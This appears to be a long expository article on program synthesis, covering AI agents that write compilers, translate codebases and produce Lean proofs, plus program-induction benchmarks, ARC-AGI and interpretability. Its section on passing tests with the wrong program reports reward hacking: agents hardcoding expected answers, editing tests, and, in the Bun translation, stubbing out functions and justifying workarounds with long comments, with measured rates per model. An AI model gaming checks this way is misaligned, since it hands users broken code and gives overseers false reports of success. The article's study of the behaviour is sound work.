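For the 20 beginners' exercises, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder little more than recursion and some basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp. It rediscovered `map`, `fold` and other standard functions, but this took five days on 64 processors, or almost a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little was unlikely to be the best approach, and suggested that future systems begin with richer resources, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages.

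Building a library also requires easier tasks to learn from first. DreamCoder could learn to sort because its training set included simpler list problems whose solutions contained the parts it needed. If every task had been as hard as sorting, it would have had no solutions to compress in the first cycle. Someone who wants one long program may not have a set of easier, related tasks.

The programs in these experiments also remained short. Those in DeepCoder's main test used five function calls, and RobustFill's training programs joined at most ten expressions. DreamCoder's sorting program is longer when written out in full, but by the end the search had to find only five calls. Stitch worked with much longer programs, but other people had already written them.

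## Language models that write large programs

Early in 2026, Anthropic, an AI company, published a 100,000-line compiler that its language model had written in two weeks. By comparison, DreamCoder's sorting program has 32 function calls even when written out in full. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, and its training text includes a lot of code written by people. For large programs, developers run the model as an agent, which can edit files, run commands and read the results in a loop.

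### A compiler by sixteen agents

A C compiler translates C programs into processor instructions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in the language Rust. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, wrote the code, merged it with the other agents' changes and moved on to another task. No agent directed the others, and none had internet access. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

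The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it fails on some projects, and its most optimized output is less efficient than the output of the standard compiler GCC with all optimizations switched off. To start Linux on a PC processor, a compiler must produce some 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so their compiler relies on GCC for this step. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded. New features and repairs often broke working code.

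The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the new code. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and saw the project as automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

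### Where the savings come from

At about ten tokens a line, the compiler is roughly a million tokens long. If a model chose each token correctly with a probability of 0.99, it would get the whole program right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵, and no search could find the program by sampling complete programs. If the program were instead split into 5,000 functions of 200 tokens, each with its own test, the model would get each function right with a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. It would need seven or eight tries per function on average, or about 37,000 tries for the whole program.

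This estimate is crude, because many different programs would be acceptable and mistakes are not independent. But it explains why agents need both a good model and a way to work on parts separately. If the probability per token were 0.5, even a single function would take 10⁶⁰ tries.

Programmers have written parsers, sorting routines and memory managers many times, so a model trained on their code gives the usual next step a high probability and most others a very low one. Small task-specific languages and DreamCoder's library had a similar effect, but a language model starts with common routines and can use a general-purpose language.

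Describing a task in words is easier than specifying it formally. Carlini asked for a compiler that depended on no other software, was compatible with GCC and could compile the Linux kernel. A logical formula for "compatible with GCC" would fill volumes. The short phrase was enough because people have written so much about C and GCC, and the model had learned from such text. Carlini also specified parts of the design, such as how the compiler should represent a program internally, but gave no details of how to build it.

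A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so dividing a program into files and functions helps by keeping each task small enough to handle. A programmer who blogs as vjeux ran into this limit while using Claude to translate JavaScript into Rust. Some files had more than 10,000 lines, and Claude either refused to open them or read them in pieces without much precision. Putting each method of the Rust version in its own file greatly improved the results. Models don't always choose such a structure. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), models had to rebuild existing programs and choose the design themselves, and they favoured single large files, unlike human programmers.

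Because the model can test and repair its code, the code doesn't have to be right the first time. This loop resembles CEGIS, with a test suite in place of the solver that looks for counterexamples. A failed test often produces an error message that points to the faulty part, but an enumerative synthesizer cannot use that message. Carlini's agents produced 140 million tokens, about 140 for every token in the finished compiler. Most of that output must have been reasoning, commands and code that they later replaced.

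The loop stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one enormous test. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more of those files to GCC. This divided the single test into many smaller ones, so each agent could look for a different bug.

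### Translating whole codebases

A program in one language can serve as the specification for a program in another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory management mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler catches many of them.

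Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents tried the guide on three files before translating all 1,448. Two other agents, told to look only for faults, reviewed each file. None of the code worked at first. At one stage, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. They then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

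With about 64 agents at the peak, the translation took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.)

The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, roughly eight times as many as the C compiler, and cost roughly eight times as much, so each project cost about 20 cents a line. Two projects with different models and different tasks are too few to show that cost generally grows in proportion to length, and a translated line is probably easier to produce than a new one. Still, the pattern contrasts sharply with exhaustive search, which requires computation that grows exponentially with program length.

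*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that translation suits agents well because the old code specifies what the new code must do, its files divide the work, and its tests can check the result. When Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, translated a Python tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript, he had no ready-made test suite, so agents ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and treated every difference as a bug. Claude then wrote more tests and ran them on four successive nights, fixing whatever failed. Anthropic also recommends checking that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken one.

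### Building from a written description

Most new software has no earlier version to copy. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, gives agents a written specification and asks for a complete repository, meaning all the files in a software project. It has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages. The best of 13 models fully solved 67.7% of them on a single attempt, and the weakest solved 11.7%.

Many failed programs pass most of their tests. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a requirements document, an interface description and an empty folder, and kept the acceptance tests hidden until the agent submitted its work. Of the 121 failed programs with complete results, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. Another 51 unsuccessful runs never received complete results. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 47 game-making tasks. The best agent, which used GPT-6-Astra,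 passed an average of 93.2% of one set of checks but met every requirement in only 26 games.

These figures are compatible because a project has many requirements. If a game had ten independent requirements and an agent met each with a probability of 0.94, the agent would meet all ten only 54% of the time. Agents could presumably repair many near misses if they saw the failing tests, as they did with Bun, but somebody would have to supply those tests.

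### Proofs as programs with a complete specification

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a theorem's statement is a complete specification, and a proof is code that Lean can check against that specification. Deductive synthesis relied on the same connection between proofs and programs, although mathematicians don't usually run their Lean proofs to compute anything.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct the next day.

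Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that code proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. People have to check that by reading the claim, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines. The rest of the check depends on Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each logical step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

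Alpöge guided the approach. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting, then finding the corresponding setting for the full problem, and says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The method is based on a 1969 proof of a similar statement, which used a technique that doesn't carry over to whole numbers. Alpöge had the idea of replacing that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

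The proof's line count was a poor guide to its difficulty. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports proves the same results and passed independent checks. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that other programmers had found that deleting unused code would remove only about 8% of the original. Sernau's method was to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplify it across the old file boundaries and condense it again. Some parts also needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code for the shorter version, with direction and advice from people.

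Claude had already written a proof of similar size in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an 11-day run that produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents broke the proof into small theorems that Lean could check one by one. They usually reviewed each statement before trying to prove it, which exposed several false statements early.

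However, this proof follows the published argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Like the Riemann proof, it builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had written in Lean. According to Lean's website, building formal proofs without such a library is impractical.

### Using a language model to mutate programs

Genetic programming changes programs at random, but a language model can propose the changes instead. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, keeps a collection of working programs and prompts the model with some of the better ones to write an improved version. It then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the collection if it works. The search can progress even if most of the model's programs are wrong, because running and scoring them filters out the bad ones.

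One problem given to FunSearch generalizes the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values, so there are 81 cards. Players look for three cards on which each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a trio had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

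FunSearch evolved only a short function that gives each card a priority. The researchers supplied the rest of the program, which goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one that completes no trio. The score was the size of the resulting collection, so a slightly better function could earn a slightly better score.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can edit whole files up to hundreds of lines long. It needs thousands of samples from a language model, whereas FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method takes when applied twice. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from the company Sakana AI, used only about 150 samples to improve on a result about packing circles into a square.

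These programs are much shorter than a compiler, but they contain ideas that nobody had written down. The method works because the score measures exactly what the researchers want. A computer can determine whether a collection of 512 cards contains a trio.

### Passing the tests with the wrong program

Ordinary software rarely has such an exact measure of success, and a test suite checks only some of what users need. An agent can pass the tests by storing the expected answers in the code it writes, like the program that always prints "Smith, J.", or by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it can arise when developers train models by rewarding success on coding tasks, because an unintended solution may earn as high a reward as the intended one.

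Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, published measurements of reward hacking in December, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures for 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
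| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, the next best model cheated 39% of the time, and Grok cheated 78% of the time. Even a low rate can matter in a large project. At a rate of 0.8%, the compiler project's 2,000 sessions would have included 16 with cheating.

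Extra tests may not be the best defence against cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. A language model that read the code was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and tests the agents had not seen improved detection only slightly.

This also happened in the Bun project. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the troublesome functions with stubs, placeholders that don't do the work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

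A program that wasn't written to exploit its tests can also pass them all and still be wrong. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks on some systems, and the Rust version passed all of them before it replaced the old version. Nineteen new faults still appeared afterwards, all since fixed. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

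A proof gives much stronger assurance than tests. Arnania and colleagues cite CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that translation preserves a program's meaning. The compiler that the 16 agents wrote has no such proof, and its 99% pass rate doesn't establish how it handles code unlike the tests.

### More code, few more releases

Writing code is also only one stage in producing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more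 releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for people to still review changes and manage releases. They also found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps had not risen in any of them. Their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly, so the results don't establish a limit on the size of program a model can write. The results do suggest that writing code was never the only bottleneck. A 17-fold increase in lines may also partly reflect wordier code, as in the first Riemann proof.

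### How much of the old problem remains

Agents write hundreds of thousands of lines of code in general-purpose languages, and the cost of the two best-documented projects was roughly proportional to their length. These results may suggest that program synthesis now scales, and the theorems about worst cases don't contradict them.

On a more cautious interpretation, synthesis scales where human code and descriptions supply most of the information. Carlini's agents could compare their work against GCC and use test suites built by other people, and their model had learned from human code. The old version of Bun contained nearly everything the new one needed. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published argument.

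The Riemann proof is the hardest case for this interpretation, because nobody had a proof to follow. Alpöge supplied the approach and Mathlib many of the tools, but much of the argument was new. The cautious view can still hold if it is extended to include feedback from a checker. Lean can confirm each intermediate theorem separately, just as the score in FunSearch rewards each small improvement. In the successful projects, the agents could tell whether a part was right before the whole was finished, either from human knowledge or from an automatic check.

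A long random parity offers no such help, even to a language model. Ordinary programs known only by their inputs and outputs probably lie somewhere in between. Recovering such a program must be done without a description, function names or separate tests for each part, so it is a much better test of the two interpretations than another large project with good documentation.

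## Inferring programs from behaviour alone

Some tests of this harder task give language models a fixed list of inputs and outputs, while others let them choose their own inputs or read the program's manual. The task is similar to explaining a neural network from its behaviour, because a trained network comes with no description of its algorithm, but researchers can run it on any input.

### Learning from a fixed set of examples

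In 2024, language models could write good code from descriptions but did poorly when given only examples. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) showed that further training largely fixed this, as long as the new tasks resembled the training tasks. The tasks were transforming lists of numbers, editing text, and drawing figures in LOGO, a language whose programs move a pen across a page. The model received each drawing as a grid of characters, with digits for the brightness of each patch.

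Plenty of code is available for training, but little of it comes with useful inputs and outputs. Li and Ellis therefore started from a small set of solved tasks, such as 50 list problems or 200 drawings, and had a language model write many variations of the programs, with new inputs. Running each program on its inputs gave the correct outputs. They trained a code model with 33 billion parameters to predict each program from its inputs and outputs, much as DreamCoder trained its recognition model on programs it had generated.

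On a hard collection of text-editing tasks, the trained model solved 82%, while Excel's FlashFill feature solved 33%. The model could also write programs that FlashFill's language cannot express. Given examples such as "NY" → "New York", it wrote out a table of American states, using knowledge that was not in the examples. Its candidates included a correct program for 88% of the tasks, so for 6% of them it found a correct program but returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples. FlashFill++, a newer system designed for such tasks, found a correct program for nearly all of them, but its designers did not report how often it returned that program.

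The trained model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and a computer discarded the programs that failed on the examples. Even a few thousand attempts cover only a tiny share of the possible Python programs.

Accuracy fell when the training tasks were less like the test tasks. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 76% of the hard text tasks after training on variations of similar tasks, but only 59% after training on variations of easier tasks from the SyGuS competition.

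Li and Ellis narrowed this gap by letting the model learn from its own search. They gave it unsolved tasks of the new kind, added any solutions it found to the starting set, generated new variations and trained it again. This raised accuracy by around ten percentage points or more in every domain. A model that had trained only on LOGO programs of up to 12 lines solved roughly three times as many drawings that needed longer programs. But it only learned to solve drawings similar to those it could already solve occasionally. It never solved the others, although a model trained on long programs could. DreamCoder had the same limitation.

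### One output and no inputs

In the most extreme version of the task, the learner sees a single sequence and must write the shortest program that prints it. Without the length requirement, the learner could write a program that just stores the sequence and prints it. The length of the shortest program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sequence of 74 numbers of 8 bits each, or 592 bits. Some of the numbers look random, but one stretch rises from 110 to 173 in steps of 3, and two others rise in steps of 1 and 5. A program that generates these stretches, copies a repeated piece and stores the rest takes 320 bits, of which 181 hold the numbers without a pattern.

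The data came from recorded speech, Wikipedia text, human DNA and the output of random programs in a small language. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, wrote a program that correctly printed a piece of recorded speech.

| Length of sequence (bytes) | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 47.1% | 29.9% | 20.9% | 14.2% |

This mostly measures how well models copy, rather than how much harder induction gets with size. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs for real data and found that more than 95% just repeated the input in some form. A model is more likely to make a mistake copying 128 numbers than copying 16.

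The sequences from random programs are a better test of induction because they contain patterns to find. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 44.7% of them, and only about a fifth of the correct programs in the inspected sample were copies. A specialised model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million programs from the same source, reached 92.5%. Its correct programs were 56% of the size of the output of gzip, a standard compression tool. But its accuracy on real sequences of 128 bytes was at most 0.1%.

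That collapse partly reflects the design of the test. Recorded speech contains noise, so the shortest program that reproduces a recording exactly may be almost as long as the recording. The specialised model couldn't simply copy the recording either, because its training programs stored at most 125 arbitrary numbers. Still, the model had learned to recognise only the patterns of one small language.

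### Choosing which inputs to try

A learner that can choose its inputs may need far fewer of them. Gradient descent fails on a random parity over 30 bits, but 30 inputs are enough to identify it if each has a single 1 in a different position, because the output is odd exactly when that position belongs to the hidden set. If a tax rate changes at some whole-number income below a million, 20 queries can find the threshold, because each one halves the remaining range.

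Queries help much less when only a rare input changes a program's output. If a program prints 1 for one 30-bit password and 0 for everything else, guessing the password takes about half a billion attempts on average.

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models use such freedom. The model has to reproduce a hidden Python function. It starts with 10 examples and can query the function until it has seen 30. It can also use a testing tool twice to look for an input on which its program and the hidden function differ. This is a form of CEGIS in which a language model proposes the programs and the checker can miss mistakes.

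The 1,114 functions come from standard programming exercises and average fewer than ten lines. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored 52.7%, the highest of 18 models. The others scored between 4.8% and 47.7%. When Wei and colleagues kept the functions' real names, such as `is_palindrome`, o3-mini's score rose to 59.5%, so even a two-word description helps.

In the same experiment, the first program that o3-mini wrote fitted all ten examples in 67.6% of the tasks but passed the testing tool in only 38.9%, so more than four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. Raising the limit from 10 examples to 30 increased o3-mini's final success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%, averaged over the versions with and without names. Additional calls to the testing tool also helped.

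In one task, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. The model's first program compared every pair of items. The testing tool then found a list that caused an error in the hidden function but not in the model's program. The model correctly concluded that the function put the items into a set, which Python allows only for certain types of item. An error message can therefore reveal how a function works even when its normal outputs don't.

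*RevengeBench* (2026) extends the idea to 75 programs that play games. The learner watches a program play and can design opponents to provoke informative moves. The learner has less control than in CodeARC because it can only create situations that the rules of the game allow.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can rebuild complete software. ProgramBench, by Yang and colleagues, uses 200 open-source projects that range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. The agent can run the original program but cannot read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per project, then compare the rebuilt program's outputs with the original's.

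The agent also gets the program's documentation, which makes the task easier than working from behaviour alone. To find an undocumented option with an eight-letter name, it could have to try up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, names. Yang and colleagues checked their tests and found none that used an undocumented option.

In May 2026, none of nine models rebuilt any program well enough to pass every test. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Models did better on small command-line tools than on large systems such as the video converter FFmpeg.

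The same model did much better on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR. It has 25 programs, and an agent has to pass every test to solve a task. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Opus 4.7 led in June with 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimates about 30% for the leading models of a year earlier. Every model could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the large ones.

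A failed attempt can still come very close. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, but the result doesn't count as a solution because it failed one of 2,001 tests. The attempt took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job.

The gap between 0% and 56% is probably not due only to the benchmarks using different programs. Opus 4.7 spent an average of just $3.81 on each ProgramBench task and always stopped before reaching the time and step limits. In MirrorCode, Epoch AI gives agents some of the tests and a command that runs them, and hides the rest, an average of 34%. Agents can therefore see when their program fails, which gives them a reason to continue and a clue about what to fix.

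Agents can also do better by studying a program before they copy it. *SpecFirst* (2026) describes the usual method as a loop in which the agent tries some inputs, reads the documentation and writes code until it judges the result complete. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into separate sessions. In the first, an agent explores the original program and takes notes, but writes no code. In the second, an agent writes the new program from the notes, without access to the original. In the third, an agent compares the two programs and lists the differences for the next round.

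They tested this on ProgramBench with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters:

| Method | ProgramBench tests passed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.87% |
| With extra training on rebuilding programs | 42.84% |
| With separate sessions | 55.71% |
| With both | 56.25% |

Separate sessions helped much more than extra training, which added very little once the sessions were in place. The gain cannot be attributed entirely to better exploration, because this method also reviews the code repeatedly and returns to an earlier version when the code no longer compiles.

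Newer models' scores on ProgramBench can be hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 had a "fallback rate" of 100% on this benchmark. In independent tests, the model refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a score reported for Fable 5 may not measure its own ability.

Two other benchmarks give the agent only a running program. In *GameReplica* (2026), agents play 25 web games, each at five levels of difficulty, and write copies of them. The best agent scored 71.6% overall, and the others scored between 4.0% and 43.0%. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) uses websites and mobile apps, which the agent sees as pixels and controls with a pointer and keyboard. It separates three causes of failure: the agent may never discover a feature (for instance, because it never opens the settings menu), may misread what the feature does, or may understand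 it but fail to program it.

### ARC-AGI and learning from a few grids

The longest record of induction from very few examples comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

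A simple puzzle in this style might use grids with three rows. In the first pair, a red cell moves from the top of its column to the bottom. The rule could be "turn the grid upside down" or "coloured cells fall". In the second pair, a column that reads red, blue, empty from top to bottom becomes empty, red, blue. Turning it upside down would have produced empty, blue, red, so the rule must be "coloured cells fall".

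Early solvers searched for programs in a hand-built language. The winner of a 2020 contest, who competed as icecuber, wrote a collection of grid operations and had a computer look for combinations that fitted every pair. This solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. If such a language has an operation that makes cells fall, the example takes one step. Otherwise, the search has to build the rule from smaller operations, which may take too long.

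A language model can instead write the rule as a few lines of Python that collect the coloured cells in each column and put the empty ones on top. Ryan Greenblatt described this approach in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). GPT-4o wrote around 8,000 programs per puzzle, and his system chose among them by running them on the given pairs. It solved half of a public set of puzzles.

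A network can also predict the new grid directly, without writing down a rule. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared this with writing programs, using the same type of network and the same training puzzles for both. Writing programs worked better for precise calculations and combinations of several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for vaguer visual concepts. Because the two approaches solved different puzzles, using both gave the best results.

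Other systems learn from their own failed searches. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, describes a system that trains a language model on failed programs, each paired with a puzzle it does solve. For example, a program that turns grids upside down fails the example puzzle but correctly solves a puzzle made from its own outputs. This training helped the system solve 52% of a public test set.

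Scores on the later versions have risen quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the harder second version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The third version replaces pairs of grids with interactive games that have no instructions. Players must work out what their actions do and what the goal is, so they choose their own experiments. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to the same results. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard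 setup. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that a low score can reflect the setup as well as the model's ability to infer rules.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 settled on a false theory about a progress timer and spent the opening clicking on things to fit it. In another, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that something was being mirrored, but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong as explanations without committing to reflection. A good learner has to consider enough explanations and decide when the evidence favours one.

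The ARC scores are strong evidence that models can now work out unfamiliar rules from little data, but weaker evidence of program induction, because a model only has to submit a grid or a series of moves. It may have no explicit rule that a person could read or run on other inputs. The rules are also short and people can work them out, so even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a model could recover a long program or one based on ideas unfamiliar to people.

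### What makes a program hard to recover

The length of the shortest solution largely determines how hard an enumerative search is. Li and Ellis checked whether this also holds for their trained model by comparing each program's length with the computation needed to find it. Length was a poor predictor, and the probability that the model assigned to the program after seeing the examples was a much better one. As Li and Ellis acknowledge, this doesn't explain why some programs get a higher probability than others.

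Size matters more for whole applications. Among the ProgramBench attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the original program had a median of 3,068 lines, compared with 8,635 for the full set. But a larger program also has more features to discover and copy, so an accumulation of small errors, as in the game-making tasks, could explain much of the decline in success even if each feature were no harder to find. The gotree project cost less than two cents per line of the original program, which is hard to reconcile with a search that needs multiplicatively more computation for every added line.

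Familiarity is harder to measure, because the models have probably seen the code of many of these open-source programs. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently seen. ProgramBench also tested models by requiring a different programming language from the original. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of three GPT models rose by 4.2 percentage points each. Memorised code is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results.

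Knowing the general kind of program probably matters more than remembering its code. An agent that rebuilds a file-compression tool knows what such tools do before it runs any commands. The specialised model in the KoLMogorov Test had no such advantage on real data, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to almost zero on sequences no longer than a short paragraph. In these experiments, changing the kind of task could reduce performance more than a large increase in size.

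Choosing the inputs helps, but it is unclear how much. It added about five percentage points for o3-mini in CodeARC, where the functions were short and the budget was 30 examples. The gain could be much larger for a program with many separate features, or close to nothing for one with a hidden password. To find out, researchers would have to give the same large programs, without manuals, to agents that can choose inputs and agents that can't. The programs would also have to be of a kind that nobody has written before, to match the task of recovering an unknown algorithm from a trained network.

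## Turning trained networks into programs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by identifying the computations its parts carry out. A complete explanation would amount to a program that people can read. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that finding such a program is much like program synthesis, so interpretability would be just as hard to scale.

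### Casper's argument and the replies

The argument has four steps:

1. To explain a network, researchers propose a mechanism and then test whether the network really works that way.
2. Testing may not be very difficult, but to propose a mechanism somebody has to write a program that matches the network. Working from the task, or from the network's inputs and outputs, is program synthesis or induction. Working from the weights is like translating code from one programming language into another.
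3. Synthesis and induction fail on large problems. In 2023, even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic, although people can read both languages. Nobody can read a network's weights in that way, so translating them should be harder still.
4. Researchers have mostly explained small networks that do simple tasks, for which a person can guess the program. This says little about large networks, just as solving small synthesis problems by hand says little about how to solve large ones.

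Casper added that if a person can easily write a program for a task, nobody needs deep learning for it. The networks researchers could explain were therefore unlike the ones that matter in practice. Casper concluded that automatic ways of proposing mechanisms were the only hope for making this research useful, and that AI safety researchers doing mechanistic work should prioritize them.

The third step is the most outdated, now that agents have translated the half-million lines of Bun from Zig into Rust. But programmers had given the Zig code names, comments, separate files and a large test suite, and a network trained by gradient descent comes with none of these.

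One commenter at the time thought it possible but far from obvious that interpretability requires program synthesis, and pointed out that toy problems in science have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper found this plausible but vague, and replied that toy networks avoid the hard part of the problem and that six years of studying small circuits had shown no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

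Others noted that interpretability researchers already compared their work to recovering source code from compiled software. Casper replied that these comparisons were analogies and did not supply methods. Casper thought that missing the link to program synthesis had led to a lot of unproductive work on toy problems.

A third commenter asked why the comparison should single out program synthesis. Equations that predict the movements of the stars are also a kind of program, so on this view astronomers have been doing program synthesis for centuries. This is a good objection to the argument that interpretability won't scale because it is program synthesis. Astronomers did find their equations, so calling a problem synthesis doesn't establish how hard it is. The difficulty depends on how long the program is, whether researchers can find its parts separately, and what evidence they have besides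 inputs and outputs.

Full automation may also be too strict a requirement. Another commenter suggested that people could keep contributing as long as their work grew much more slowly than the network. If it grew with the logarithm of the network's size, for example, each doubling of the number of neurons would add the same amount of human work, and a thousandfold increase would add only about ten times that amount.

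### What researchers can see inside a network

A small example shows how much more information a network provides than a black box. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, neither of them negative, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x − y if that is positive, otherwise 0

h₂ = y

output = h₁ + h₂

The network returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Two programs describe this behaviour. One starts with y and adds the amount, if any, by which x exceeds it. The other returns x if x is larger and y otherwise. Their outputs are the same on every input, so it's impossible to tell them apart from examples alone.

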